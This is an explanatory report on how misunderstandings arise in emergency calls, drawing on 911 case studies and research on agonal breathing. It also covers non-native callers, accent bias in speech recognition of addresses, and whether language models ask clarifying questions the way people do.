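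The words in Garcia's title match those of a social worker who called 911 in Washington State in February 2012, so this is very probably the call. She had brought two boys to visit their father, Josh Powell, at his house. According to 6abc's *8 minutes to send cops to Powell home*, she said that something really weird had happened. The children had gone inside, and Powell would not let her in. She could hear one of the boys crying. While looking for the address, she added, "But I think I need help right away."

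In the 911 call about Josh Powell, who killed his two sons and himself, the dispatcher repeatedly asked the caller who she was, why she was there and what car she was driving. The Los Angeles Times' *Deputies sent to Josh Powell's house 8 minutes after 911 call* (2012) reports that he took nearly eight minutes to send anyone. According to KSL's *Dispatcher reprimanded for Josh Powell incident*, when she asked how long the police would take, he said they had to respond to "life-threatening situations first". She began to say that this could be one.

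The exchange about life-threatening situations is almost the same as the one in Dallas 28 years earlier. GlobalPost's *Josh Powell 911 operator calls own handling of emergency ‘clumsy’* (2012) reports a later interview in which this dispatcher, who had 18 years of experience, said he had not recognised "the lethal quality" of the call. The caller's opening words, "Something really weird has happened" followed by "What should I do?", made the call sound like a request for advice, and neither she nor the dispatcher established what she feared might be happening inside.

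### Mishearing a word and misreading a person

When a call-taker mishears "fifteen", either person can identify the number as the problem, and the caller can say it again. But if a caller takes a question for a refusal, there is no misheard word to repeat. The nurse in Dallas could have repeated the same question clearly and made the misunderstanding worse each time.

A repair of this second sort has to make the purpose clear, as in "I'm asking so that I know what to send" or "Are you telling me that the children are in danger?" In *The Angry Caller*, a column for dispatchers, Coose recommends saying "Let me see if I understand you correctly" to stop an argument, because an angry person wants to be heard. Anselmo (2026), in *Responding To Reluctant Callers*, writes from experience as a police dispatcher that continuing to question a reluctant caller can make them more agitated. Both are practitioners'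 advice rather than trial results, but they fit what happened in Dallas.

The three calls attracted attention because people died, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. A single case can show turn by turn how a failure happened. It can also disprove a general rule, such as the idea that people with real emergencies always sound upset. It can't show how common the failure is, since call-takers ask for names and addresses first on many calls that end well. It also can't show that a different reply would have changed the outcome. Boff's stepmother might have died even if the nurse had sent an ambulance in the first minute. Researchers have to count cases across many calls to learn how often a particular kind of answer misleads call-takers.

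### "Sort of breathing"

*'She's sort of breathing'* (Riou, Ball and colleagues, 2018) examines the question "Is she breathing?" on calls to the ambulance service in Perth. After a cardiac arrest, callers mistake gasps, known as agonal breathing, for breathing. These gasps are a sign that the heart stopped recently and that the patient has a better chance of surviving than most if someone starts CPR.

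The researchers randomly selected 100 calls in which the call-taker had recognised a cardiac arrest and 100 in which the call-taker had not, from 1,382 eligible cases that paramedics had confirmed as cardiac arrests. After exclusions, 89 recognised and 87 unrecognised cases remained. The researchers sorted the callers' answers into plain ones, such as "he's breathing", and qualified ones, such as "yes but gasping", "yep just" or "uh intermittently".

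| Caller's answer to "Is he/she breathing?" | Calls | Call-taker entered "breathing" | Call-taker recognised the arrest during the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain yes | 63 | 59 (94%) | 14 (22%) |
| Qualified yes | 50 | 47 (94%) | 18 (36%) |
| No | 44 | 4 (9%) | 42 (95%) |
| No direct answer, such as "I don't know" | 19 | 8 (42%) | 15 (79%) |

Call-takers usually recorded a qualified answer such as "yes but gasping" in the same way as a plain "yes". Their software let them record breathing as "ineffective", but they did so for only two of the 50 qualified answers. They recognised a somewhat larger share of the arrests after a qualified yes than after a plain one, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

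The last row shows that callers who failed to answer the question served the patient better than callers who said "yes, but". A call-taker who hears "I don't know" knows that something is missing (a non-understanding), but one who hears "yes, just" can enter "breathing" and move on with a misunderstanding. This happened in the earlier Perth call, when the call-taker accepted the daughter's "yeah".

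The time spent asking about breathing may also affect whether call-takers recognise an arrest. The question and answer about breathing took a median of 7 seconds in the calls where the call-taker recognised the arrest and 4 seconds in the others. An earlier study of the same protocol found that establishing the patient's age took 5.5 seconds. Riou and colleagues find it troubling that call-takers spend about as long on age as on breathing, and they recommend training call-takers to listen for whatever follows the "yes". Their figures don't prove that three more seconds would help, because a call-taker who already suspects an arrest is likely to ask more.

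The percentages also describe this sample rather than Perth as a whole, because the researchers deliberately included about as many missed arrests as recognised ones. Perth call-takers missed an estimated 15% of arrests or fewer. Some patients may have been breathing normally when the call began and gone into arrest before paramedics arrived, in which case the caller's "yes" was correct.

### Why "yes" is weak evidence

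People answer "yes" to yes-no questions far more often than "no". Riou and colleagues cite research on conversation in ten languages, which found that the share of confirming answers ranged from 72% in English to 88% in Korean. This must be partly because people tend to ask about things they already believe, and are usually right. But linguists also find a social preference for agreement, and the Perth callers seem to have followed it. They said "no" when they were sure, but when in doubt they said "yes" and added a qualification.

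Fear adds to the problem, especially when call-takers ask leading questions. Pagenkop warns in a professional journal for dispatchers that an emotional caller who is asked "Your husband's awake?" may absent-mindedly answer "yeah, yeah, sounds good".

When a call-taker reads back a house number, the caller's "yes" is informative only if the caller is willing to say "no" to a wrong number. Suppose, to invent some figures, that call-takers read back a house number in 100 calls and have it right in 80. If all 20 callers who hear a wrong number object, every "yes" confirms a correct number. If 10 of them say "yes" anyway, the call-takers hear 90 yeses, and after 10 of those (one in nine) they send a crew to the wrong house.

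Asking "Fifty?" on Alder Street only helps if the caller is listening and feels able to contradict the person who controls the ambulance. The call-taker gets stronger evidence when the caller's answer contains something she could not have copied from the question. If the caller says "Fifteen, one five" or "No, fifty is the other end of the street", the call-taker can compare it with the screen. When asking about breathing, the call-taker learns more from a description of what the patient is doing than from another "yeah".

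### Callers speaking a second language

A bare "yes" is even weaker evidence when the caller may not have understood the question. Riou and colleagues excluded calls in which either person was a non-native English speaker, so their figures don't cover this case.

*Interactional challenges for non-native speakers of English in emergency telephone calls* (Garcia, 2022) examines three problematic calls, taken from publicly available recordings, between native-speaking call-takers and audibly non-native callers. The callers' accents and grammar caused some difficulties directly and also interfered with the routines meant to catch them. Garcia found that ordinary repair and confirmation could produce hidden mismatches. When a call-taker asks for confirmation, the caller gives the expected kind of answer and the conversation continues, but the two understand differently what they have agreed. This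 could leave information wrong or missing. Because Garcia chose calls that had gone badly, they can't show how often this happens.

On Alder Street, a caller with limited English might answer "Is the fire in your house or next door?" with "Yes". That answer doesn't fit the question, which is the call-taker's only sign that the caller did not understand. If the call-taker tries to help by simplifying the question to "It's next door?", that sign disappears, because "yes" now fits whether or not the caller understood.

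*Reasons for delays in the implementation of telephone-assisted bystander CPR* (Castro, 2017) compared 60 cardiac arrest calls from callers with limited English and 52 from other callers, all made in King County, Washington, from 2010 to 2012. The comparison gives some idea of the effect on patients, but it covers only delays, not missed arrests, because the call-taker eventually identified the need for CPR in every call.

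CPR started late or not at all in 58 of the 60 limited-English calls (97%) and in roughly two-thirds of the others. Ambiguous answers initially kept the call-taker from recognizing that the patient needed CPR in 12 of the limited-English calls (20%) and in one of the others (2%). The odds of this were about 13 times as high for callers with limited English, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 102, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. In more than half of the calls with ambiguous answers, the call-taker at first missed that the patient was unconscious.

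Language was only one of the causes. Callers with limited English left the phone twice as often as other callers (27% against 13.5%), and some were not with the patient, perhaps because a relative had asked them to call. The classification is also unreliable, because call-takers ticked a box when they judged that a caller had limited English, and they may have been more likely to tick it when a call was going badly.

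Castro also found, surprisingly, that once the call-taker had mentioned CPR, callers caused a delay in fewer of the limited-English calls (25%) than the others (40%). An earlier analysis of the same data found that the gap between the call-taker's first mention of CPR and the start of instructions was 70% shorter in limited-English calls. Neither difference was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, Castro suggests, callers with limited English may lack the vocabulary to argue and so be more likely to follow directions. That saves time, but the call-taker can't tell from a lack of objections whether the caller has understood where to put their hands.

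King County's call-takers could add an interpreter to the call by phone, though Castro notes that three-way calls are stressful and hard to maintain. An interpreter also only removes the language barrier. Los Angeles Times' *Tragic Catch-911 for dying woman* describes a man at a pay phone outside a hospital who told a 911 dispatcher through an interpreter that his girlfriend was dying inside and that the nurses would not help her. The dispatcher struggled to make sense of the situation and urged him to contact a doctor or nurse. The translation was clear enough, but the dispatcher did not expect an emergency caller to ask for rescue from a hospital.

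Establishing what works better is harder, but one Swedish call offers a detailed example. Osvaldsson, Persson-Thunqvist and Cromdal (2012), in *Comprehension checks, clarifications, and corrections in an emergency call*, analysed a conversation between a call-taker and a 12-year-old girl who was not a native speaker of Swedish. Much of what the two did to understand each other came before any misunderstanding had appeared. Each checked both the other's understanding and their own. They also showed in passing what they had understood, without asking for confirmation. In the Alder Street example, a call-taker does this by asking "And is anyone inside number fifteen?" The question moves the call along and gives a caller who meant the house next door a chance to say so.

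When trouble did arise, the girl and the call-taker repeated or paraphrased the part that had caused it, found another way to talk about it, or left it until later. Rewording matters because a caller who does not know the word "unconscious" gains little from hearing it again, but may be able to answer "Does he open his eyes when you shout?" Osvaldsson and colleagues stress that the girl worked to resolve the trouble as actively as the call-taker did, even though she was young and the call-taker controlled the questions.

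A call-taker who has only half understood can also say so. "I didn't follow that, tell me again" prompts the caller to rephrase, while a caller who hears "okay" and then the next question will assume the call-taker understood. Admitting the problem takes a few seconds and loses the call-taker some authority, but it keeps a non-understanding from becoming a misunderstanding. If the problem is the address, the call-taker can then ask the caller to say the number one digit at a time or read it from an envelope, so that a "yes" is never the only evidence that the address is right.

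## How unequal is speech recognition across accents?

When software writes down an address, its mistakes depend partly on who is speaking. Word error rate (WER), the usual measure, counts three kinds of mistake:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words the person actually spoke. S, D and I count the words that the recogniser substituted, deleted and inserted.

The Alder Street caller says, "There is smoke coming from the house next door at fifteen Alder Street," which is 13 words. If the recogniser writes "fifty" for "fifteen" and gets everything else right, S is 1, D and I are 0, and the WER is 1/13, or 7.7%. That is a good score, but the address is wrong. If the recogniser dropped "coming" instead, the WER would also be 7.7%, but the error would be harmless. WER gives every word the same weight, so a low WER doesn't guarantee a correct address.

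Inserted words count as errors but do not add to N, so WER can exceed 100%. Some researchers prefer match error rate, which adds the inserted words to the denominator, so it never exceeds 100%. The two are almost equal when a recogniser inserts few words.

### The racial gap in 2020

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched 2,141 excerpts from each group by length and by the speaker's age and gender, and compared the systems' output with transcripts by human experts. The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and it was highest for Black men, at 41%. Microsoft's system was the most accurate, with error rates of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple's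 was the least accurate, with 45% and 23%.

The recognisers got more than half the words wrong in 23% of the Black speakers' excerpts and 1.6% of the white speakers'. Average error rates don't show how often a transcript was useless.

The researchers then looked for the source of the gap. Recognisers at the time had an acoustic model, which dealt with the sounds, and a language model, which estimated which words were likely to come next. Vocabulary did not explain the difference, because the systems' word lists covered at least 98% of what both groups said. The researchers could not inspect the companies' language models, so they used three public ones instead. These predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better than the white speakers', perhaps because the Black speakers used fewer different words.

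The interviews contained 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had both said. The average error rate on these phrases was still about 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. Since the words were identical, the difference had to come from pronunciation, rhythm and pitch. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models caused the gap, probably because the companies had trained them on too little speech from Black people.

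The Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and the white speakers in California, so region may account for some of the gap, but dialect seems to matter more. Errors rose with the number of African American Vernacular English features in a person's speech. In Rochester, New York, where Black speakers used few of these features, the median error rate was 20%, compared with 18% and 15% at the two Californian sites.

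### What newer recognisers have changed

Many newer recognisers use a single neural network to turn audio into text, and their developers train them on far more speech. OpenAI, for example, trained its Whisper model on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet.

McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, tested Whisper and four commercial systems on 24 people, four for each of six first languages. Each person read 100 short sentences aloud. Whisper had a match error rate of 5.4% and AssemblyAI's system 5.6%, about the same as human transcribers had on other recordings in earlier research.

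The remaining errors varied by accent. Across the five systems, they affected 0.7% of words for four Americans reading the same sentences, about 3% for Hindi speakers and 14.3% for Vietnamese speakers.

Most participants also told a story in their own words. First language made no statistically significant difference in these stories, but with only 22 speakers, the test could easily have missed a real difference. No native speakers told the story for comparison.

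The choice of sentences also helped the recognisers. McGuire wanted the sentences to resemble what learners say, so he kept only those made up of the 2,800 most common English words, which removed names such as Whittemore and MacDougall. That is sensible for a study of language teaching, but emergency callers have to say names like these. Koenecke and colleagues had already noticed that recognisers regularly turned Humboldt, a county in California, into "humble" or "humbled".

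### Street names

Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, tested how well speech recognition models transcribe street names. They recruited 78 people in the United States, who each recorded 29 San Francisco street names in sentences like "I'm on Alemany". They ran the 2,262 recordings through 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft. They did not count harmless spelling differences as errors, such as "Caesar Chavez" for "Cesar Chavez", but the models still got 44% of the names wrong on average.

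Word error rate (WER) was a poor guide to how often street names were wrong. Whisper's largest version had a WER of 14% on the recordings but got 27% of the street names wrong. Even a one-letter error, such as "Bont" for "Font", could send a driver across the city.

The models got 64% of names right for the 19 people whose only primary language was English, and 46% for the 10 whose primary languages did not include it. The other 49 had English and at least one other primary language, and the overall average implies that the models got about 55% right for them. Even for the people whose only primary language was English, the models got more than a third of the names wrong.

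To test whether the errors came from a lack of context, the researchers told Whisper and Microsoft's Phi-4, the models that accept written instructions, that the user was about to give an address. This made almost no difference. When they supplied all 29 street names, average accuracy still reached only 76%. No real service could narrow the choice to 29 streets, so this is close to the best a prompt could achieve. Most of the remaining errors must come from confusing similar sounds.

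The researchers estimated the consequences by looking up the transcribed names on Google Maps and measuring the driving distance to the intended street. The distance averaged 1.26 miles for English-only speakers and 2.4 miles for people with a different primary language. These figures come from one small model, Whisper-Base, which got only slightly more than half the names right, so a better recogniser would send fewer people to the wrong street.

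The averages also leave out 212 recordings, about 9% of the total, for which Google Maps found no location. On an emergency call, these might be the safer mistakes, because a call-taker whose screen shows no matching street knows to ask again.

Zhou and colleagues also found a way to reduce the errors. They first tried to clone accented voices with speech software, but it gave a cloned German speaker an American accent in English. They then had the software speak other languages with a street name inserted, as in "Buongiorno, mi chiamo… Washington", and extracted the name, which gave them "Washington" with Italian sounds. They retrained Whisper-Base on fewer than 1,000 such clips, drawn from 16 languages, and tested it on the real recordings. Accuracy rose by 60% in relative terms for the multilingual speakers and more than doubled for those without English as a primary language.

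However, the clips contained the same street names as the test. When the researchers trained the model on other names, accuracy rose only from 40% to 46%, though it rose more for the people the model had served worst. To get the full benefit, a centre would need to generate clips for every street it covers, which is practical because many cities publish complete lists.

The groups compared are small, especially the group without English as a primary language, which had ten people. Primary language is also an imperfect stand-in for accent, since someone who mainly speaks Spanish may sound Californian in English, and someone who speaks only English may have a strong regional accent. The participants read from a script, and none spoke over a telephone line.

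A second set of recordings suggests that the problem goes beyond San Francisco. It covers 360 street names from 12 American cities, read by 97 people, none of whom had English as their only primary language. Whisper models of all sizes got about 24% of those names right on average.

### Why the size of the gap varies

Speech recognition can be less accurate for native speakers than for learners. In *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, Serditova and Tang (2026) used recordings of people from the Newcastle area of north-east England talking freely. They tried four recognisers and kept the most accurate, Rev AI's, which had an average word error rate of 31.95%.

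They then classified 3,005 errors, from 83 speakers, that they could trace to the dialect. Pronunciation caused 60.8% of these and vocabulary 19.6%. The recogniser wrote "lake" for "like", "mean" for "mind" and "bus" for "baths". "Five" and "nine" have the same vowel as "like", so the recogniser may also get house numbers wrong when callers give them digit by digit, although the study does not report on numbers. The percentages leave out errors caused by noise or overlapping talk, so they don't show how much of the 31.95% is due to dialect.

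Speakers aged 16 to 20 and those over 60 accounted for more of the errors than people of working age. Training data may be one reason. According to *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on speech recognition for voice agents, the standard collections consist mainly of speech from working-age adults with fairly standard accents.

Rev AI also supplied one of the five systems in McGuire's study. It did best on the learners' stories, with a match error rate of 6.3%, about a fifth of its error rate in Newcastle. But the learners were in a laboratory, all telling the same story about two people who mix up their suitcases, while the Newcastle speakers chatted about their lives using local words. The setting and style of talk can evidently affect the score as much as the accent does, so these figures don't show that a Newcastle accent is five times as hard to recognise as a learner's.

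In *You don't understand me!*, Cumbal, Moell and colleagues (2024) tested an older generation of recognisers on read and conversational Swedish. When people read aloud, Google's system had a word error rate of 16.2% for native speakers and 32.5% for learners. In conversation the gap almost disappeared, at 41.2% and 42.1%, but only because the system did badly for native speakers as well. Microsoft's system still had a clear gap in conversation, at 36% for native speakers and 51% for learners.

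| Study | What people said | Errors, first group | Errors, second group | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Interviews | 19% (white) | 35% (Black) | 16 | 1.8 |
| McGuire | Read sentences of common words | 0.7% (American) | 7.0% (non-native) | 6 | 10 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Read street names | 36% (English only) | 54% (other primary language) | 18 | 1.5 |
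| Cumbal and colleagues, Google's system | Read Swedish | 16.2% (native) | 32.5% (learners) | 16 | 2.0 |
| Cumbal and colleagues, Google's system | Swedish conversation | 41.2% (native) | 42.1% (learners) | 1 | 1.0 |

The street-name row counts wrong names and the others count wrong words, so the rows are only roughly comparable. They do show that the same gap can look large as a ratio and small as a difference. McGuire's row has by far the highest ratio, because the Americans' error rate was almost zero, but one of the smaller differences. The difference is more useful to an emergency centre, since it measures how many more words or names the software will get wrong.

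Telephone calls add difficulties that most of these studies avoided. A phone line can remove some of the high frequencies that help to distinguish consonants, and callers may be near sirens or shouting. Koenecke and colleagues excluded recordings with a lot of background noise and cut passages where people talked over each other. Zhou and colleagues tested several Deepgram recognisers made for telephone speech, but on recordings that had not passed through a phone line.

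### Compared with human listeners

Accents can make speech harder for people to understand too, as calls between native and non-native speakers show. In *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech*, Huisman, Popa and colleagues (July 2026) gave Dutch listeners and several recognisers the same recordings of children, older adults and Flemish speakers. The software did about as well as the listeners, and in some cases better. Google's telephone recogniser was the most accurate system. The researchers call these results preliminary, and the recognisers' scores depended on the choice of recordings.

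*Whisper automatic speech recognition and humans are similarly sensitive to accents* reports something similar for English. Whisper and 75 people transcribed 300 sentences from 20 speakers, half with American accents and half with Spanish ones. Accent affected Whisper and the people to a similar degree, but they used sentence context differently. Some sentences had a predictable last word, such as "The farmer milked the cows", where context can help a listener recognize an unclear "cows". In "I'm on Alemany", the words before the name don't help identify it.

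Software that scores as well as human listeners on such tests is not necessarily as good as a call-taker, because the listeners had to write down what they heard, whereas a call-taker who catches only part of a street name can ask for the rest.

### Models that process audio directly

Some newer models take in sound without a separate recogniser, and their errors might follow a different pattern. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, Elobaid (2026) tested four of them: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3n, Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Omni. Elobaid measured word accuracy, which is 100% minus the WER.

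Gemini transcribed most accurately, scoring 84% on longer recordings and 72% on short clips. On the short clips, it scored 82% in English and 36% in Telugu, a major Indian language. Phi-4 scored minus 113% in Telugu, so it made more than two errors for every word spoken.

Gemma also wrote English speech as Russian text in 19.2% of the longer English recordings. The speakers were reading from a Dostoevsky novel, and Elobaid traces the switch to a mention of Saint Petersburg. If one foreign place name can cause this, street names deserve particular attention in tests of such models.

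Elobaid compared transcription across languages, not across accents within English, so the results can't show whether processing audio directly narrows the accent gap. Three of the four models were also small, and companies have released stronger ones since.

### When the caller's own "no" goes missing

A recogniser can also miss the words that would have revealed its mistake. Cumbal and colleagues tested three systems on conversations that learners of Swedish had with a robot or a native speaker, and listed the words that all three commonly got wrong. "Förstår" (understand) and "repetera" (repeat) were on the list for learners but not for native speakers. Learners used these words to say they had not understood or to ask for repetition. The systems also had trouble with "jättesnabbt" (very fast), which learners used to complain about the robot's speed.

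The words that the systems dropped only for learners include "nej", Swedish for "no". The systems often dropped "ja" ("yes") for both groups.

Suppose a voice agent reads back "Fifty Alder Street?" and the caller answers, "No, fifty is the other end of the street." If the speech recognizer misses the "No", the caller's third-position repair is transcribed as "fifty is the other end of the street", which sounds like directions to number fifty and therefore like a confirmation of the address.

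Of 1,610 utterances of all lengths in the Swedish conversations, Google's system returned no text for 174 short ones, and Microsoft's returned none for 110. This also happened to native speakers. If a voice agent receives no text when a caller says "What?", the caller may repeat it, but the agent could also treat the silence as consent.

*Decoding disparities*, a study of Black and White patients talking with nurses at home, found a similar weakness in English. Amazon's general recogniser had a word error rate of 86% on utterances of fewer than five words and 37% on those of more than eleven. Much of the difference arose because the software attributed words to the wrong speaker when people talked fast or over each other. On an emergency call, attributing a "no" to the wrong person could do as much damage as missing it.

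The Swedish list does not show how often the systems lost each word, and current recognisers may do better. But the list suggests testing how often any system that takes calls keeps "no", "what?" and "I don't understand" in its transcripts when people with different accents say them.

### Are confidence scores equally reliable?

Speech recognisers can give each word a confidence score, which estimates how likely the word is to be right. A centre could use these scores to decide when to check a word with the caller. For example, if "fifteen" scored below 0.8, the software would ask the caller to repeat the number digit by digit.

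This works fairly only if the scores are calibrated for every group of callers, so that, for example, about 90% of the words with a score of 0.9 are correct. A recogniser can be less accurate for one accent and still be well calibrated. Callers with that accent would get lower scores and more questions, which can sound like disbelief, but not many more of their addresses would be recorded wrongly.

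Poor calibration is more dangerous. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software accepts house numbers scoring above 0.8 without asking, and that 100 numbers from each of two groups score that high. If 95 are right in one group and 80 in the other, the second group gets four times as many wrong addresses, and the difference can't be detected from the scores.

No published study seems to directly compare speech recognisers' confidence scores across accents. The closest evidence concerns speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to a particular person. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a 2023 study by Estevez and Ferrer in which unfamiliar accents harmed the calibration of these systems' scores far more than the systems' ability to tell voices apart. If speech recognisers behave the same way, their confidence scores could become misleading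 well before their accuracy collapses.

The survey also describes a system for detecting voice disorders whose scores were wrong for particular ages and genders, although this didn't show in the overall figures. Researchers fixed the problem by adjusting the scores for each group separately. To do the same for accents on an emergency call, the software would first have to guess the caller's accent, and a wrong guess could make the scores worse. Until someone tests recognisers' scores group by group, it is safer to read back every house number than only those with low scores.

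## Do language models ask for clarification as people do?

A chatbot that reads typed text can't mishear "fifteen", but it still can't tell from the Alder Street caller's report which of the two houses is on fire. A careful listener would ask, but ordinary listeners ask less often than one might expect, so a fair comparison with language models has to start from what people do.

### How often people ask

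Purver, Ginzburg and Healey, in *On the Means for Clarification in Dialogue*, searched about 150,000 words of transcribed British speech, including lessons and business meetings as well as everyday talk. Requests for clarification made up just under 3% of all sentences, and just under 4% in the everyday talk. They took these forms:

| Form | Example from the recordings | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
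| Stock phrase | "Eh?" | 31% |
| Repeating a fragment | "Two people?" | 29% |
| Asking in new words | "What did you say?" | 14% |
| A bare question word | "Who?" | 13% |
| Repeating the whole sentence | "You phoned him?" | 5% |
| Finishing the other person's sentence | "Tacos?" | 4% |
| Repeating with a question word put in | "He's what?" | 4% |

About 35% of the requests were about what words the speaker had used, and a program that reads text has little need to ask that. Without these requests, the human rate falls to a little under 2% of sentences. This is only a rough standard, because one person did all the classifying and people who know each other can leave a lot unsaid that a chatbot would have to ask about.

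People also asked promptly. Nearly four in five requests were about the sentence immediately before.

### Chatbots in conversation

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) made the first large comparison of people and language models in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They used 300 written conversations in which a human expert gave emotional support, taught English or asked for a charity donation. At each of the expert's turns, they gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, the conversation so far and had it write the next message. They then counted clarification questions, follow-up questions (which ask for more about something already understood) and acknowledgements such as "I see".

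GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain one of these than the human experts'. Human supporters asked for clarification in about 3% of their turns, and human teachers in about 4%. GPT-3.5 never asked for clarification as a supporter, and asked in 0.6% of its turns as a teacher.

The researchers suspected that the cause was how developers train chatbots. After learning from examples of good replies, a model usually goes through preference training, which adjusts it towards the replies that raters prefer. In one small open model, learning from examples made no clear difference to grounding, but as preference training went on, the timing of the model's questions and acknowledgements matched people's less and less. In a second set of models, preference training also reduced the number of questions and acknowledgements, by 7% to 12% on average. Both effects count as a loss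 of grounding, but the effect on timing was much larger.

A possible reason is that training on one of the preference datasets gave models a mild incentive not to ask. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the dataset's preferred replies and 18.4% of its rejected ones.

Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more follow-up questions made it ask them more often than people do. When it played the supporter, the share of its turns with follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42%, compared with 28% for people, and its timing barely improved. People didn't agree closely on the timing either. Their agreement on the same support conversations averaged about 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

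Those models are now several generations old, and they were role-playing. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied records of real use from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat logs. They reported that the models were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification and sixteen times less likely to make follow-up requests.

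That comparison is between chatbots and their own users. Users sought or gave clarification in 6% of their turns, and the models did so in 2%. The researchers also examined MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a human plays the assistant, and those human assistants also sought or gave clarification in 2% of their turns. The tasks differ, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but the threefold gap between users and models is not evidence that a human assistant would have asked for clarification more often than the models did.

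The sixteenfold gap has a similar weakness, because "Can you make it longer?" counts as a follow-up request, and that question is natural from a user but odd from an assistant. This difference in roles may not explain the whole gap, since users in MultiWOZ made only 1.7 times as many follow-up requests as the human assistants did.

The users' responses are better evidence of a problem. Users talking to the chatbot corrected it in 18% of their turns, compared with 3% for users talking to a human assistant. The models gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. A long reply that covers several interpretations can replace a clarifying question, but the user then has to find the part that applies.

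### A test of when to ask

The same researchers built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests, from the WildChat records. They first trained a small model to predict, from the request alone, how the user would react to the chatbot's reply. They then selected requests for which the prediction was confident and correct. The model being tested should ask a clarification question if the user had gone on to correct the chatbot or clarify something, ask a follow-up question if the user had built on the reply, and otherwise just answer.

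Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the right response 23% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three responses would score 33%. The models did worse than chance because they almost always answered. They were right 96% of the time when they should have answered, but only 2% of the time when they should have asked a question. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before replying, scored 25%.

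Shaikh and colleagues also tried running a forecasting model on each request first and adding an instruction to ask for clarification when it predicted trouble. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 54%. The test was somewhat biased towards the method, because the requests had been selected using similar forecasters. On ordinary conversations, the forecaster was only slightly better than chance.

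Some of the benchmark's expected answers are also debatable. A clarifying question is obviously the right response to "I need to remove a heart". In RIFTS, it is also the expected response to "What causes tailbone pain?", but many people would be content with a list of common causes.

### The same instructions for people and models

In the Minecraft building game, an "architect" who can see a target structure types instructions to a "builder" who can't. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, gave several models the text of 100 such conversations between people, up to chosen points. Experts had already marked phrases that could refer to more than one thing.

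In one conversation, the architect asked for a block on each side of "the previous one". The human builder guessed wrong. After the architect objected, the builder moved the blocks and asked "like that?" A model given the same instruction asked which block the architect meant.

The human builders asked about none of the 16 phrases that could refer to more than one object in the game, while the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, asked a relevant question about five. People asked instead about missing details of the task, such as "what color blocks ?" They also asked about the next steps ("are we repeating the structure?") and checked their work after acting. The models asked good but wordier questions about missing details, and they never acted first and then asked "like that?"

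The comparison can't show how often the models would have asked unprompted, because the researchers told them they must include a question if anything might be unclear, and the required format had a slot for one. It does show that even fairly small models could write a sensible question. Reasoning seemed to help, as the older Llama 2 asked 276 questions by default and 303 or 327 when prompted to think step by step.

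The builders' habit of guessing was reasonable because removing a block in the game takes only a moment. Asking "Like that?" works much as a read-back does, but it depends on the mistake being easy to see and undo, which isn't the case when a fire engine goes to the wrong house.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

A model that doesn't ask for clarification may have missed a second meaning, or it may have noticed it and answered anyway. To separate the two, Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models the same 1,000 factual questions in two settings. The models had to answer each question in one and say whether it was ambiguous in the other. The dataset's annotators had classed 575 of the questions as ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films.

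The table gives the results for five of the models. The share of clear questions that each model wrongly classified as ambiguous is calculated from its accuracy.

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0% |
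| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0% |

Most of the models labeled well over half of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but every model asked for clarification on fewer than 5% of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but it asked about clear questions as often as about ambiguous ones.

When a model is asked to judge whether a question is ambiguous, it is given a definition of ambiguity and only needs to find a second reading. To ask for clarification when it has been told to answer, it must look for a second reading without being prompted, decide that the difference matters, and ask a question instead of answering. If any of these steps fails, the user gets a direct answer and no sign that another reading existed.

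Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers people find useful, which they think teaches models not to express uncertainty. That fits the preference data in which clarifying questions were more common among rejected replies. But the experiment did not vary the training, and the models' poor ability to tell which questions were ambiguous could also explain the result. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification whenever it would have classified a question as ambiguous, it would have done so for about 725 of the 1,000 questions, and more than a third of those requests would have been unnecessary.

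Almost any sentence can be read in more than one way. A model asked to examine the Alder Street report could find the two houses, but it could also object that a city may have two Alder Streets or that the smoke may come from a barbecue. A call-taker has to pick out the uncertainties that affect where the engine goes. Calling a sentence ambiguous is much easier, so success at it is weak evidence that a model would ask the right question.

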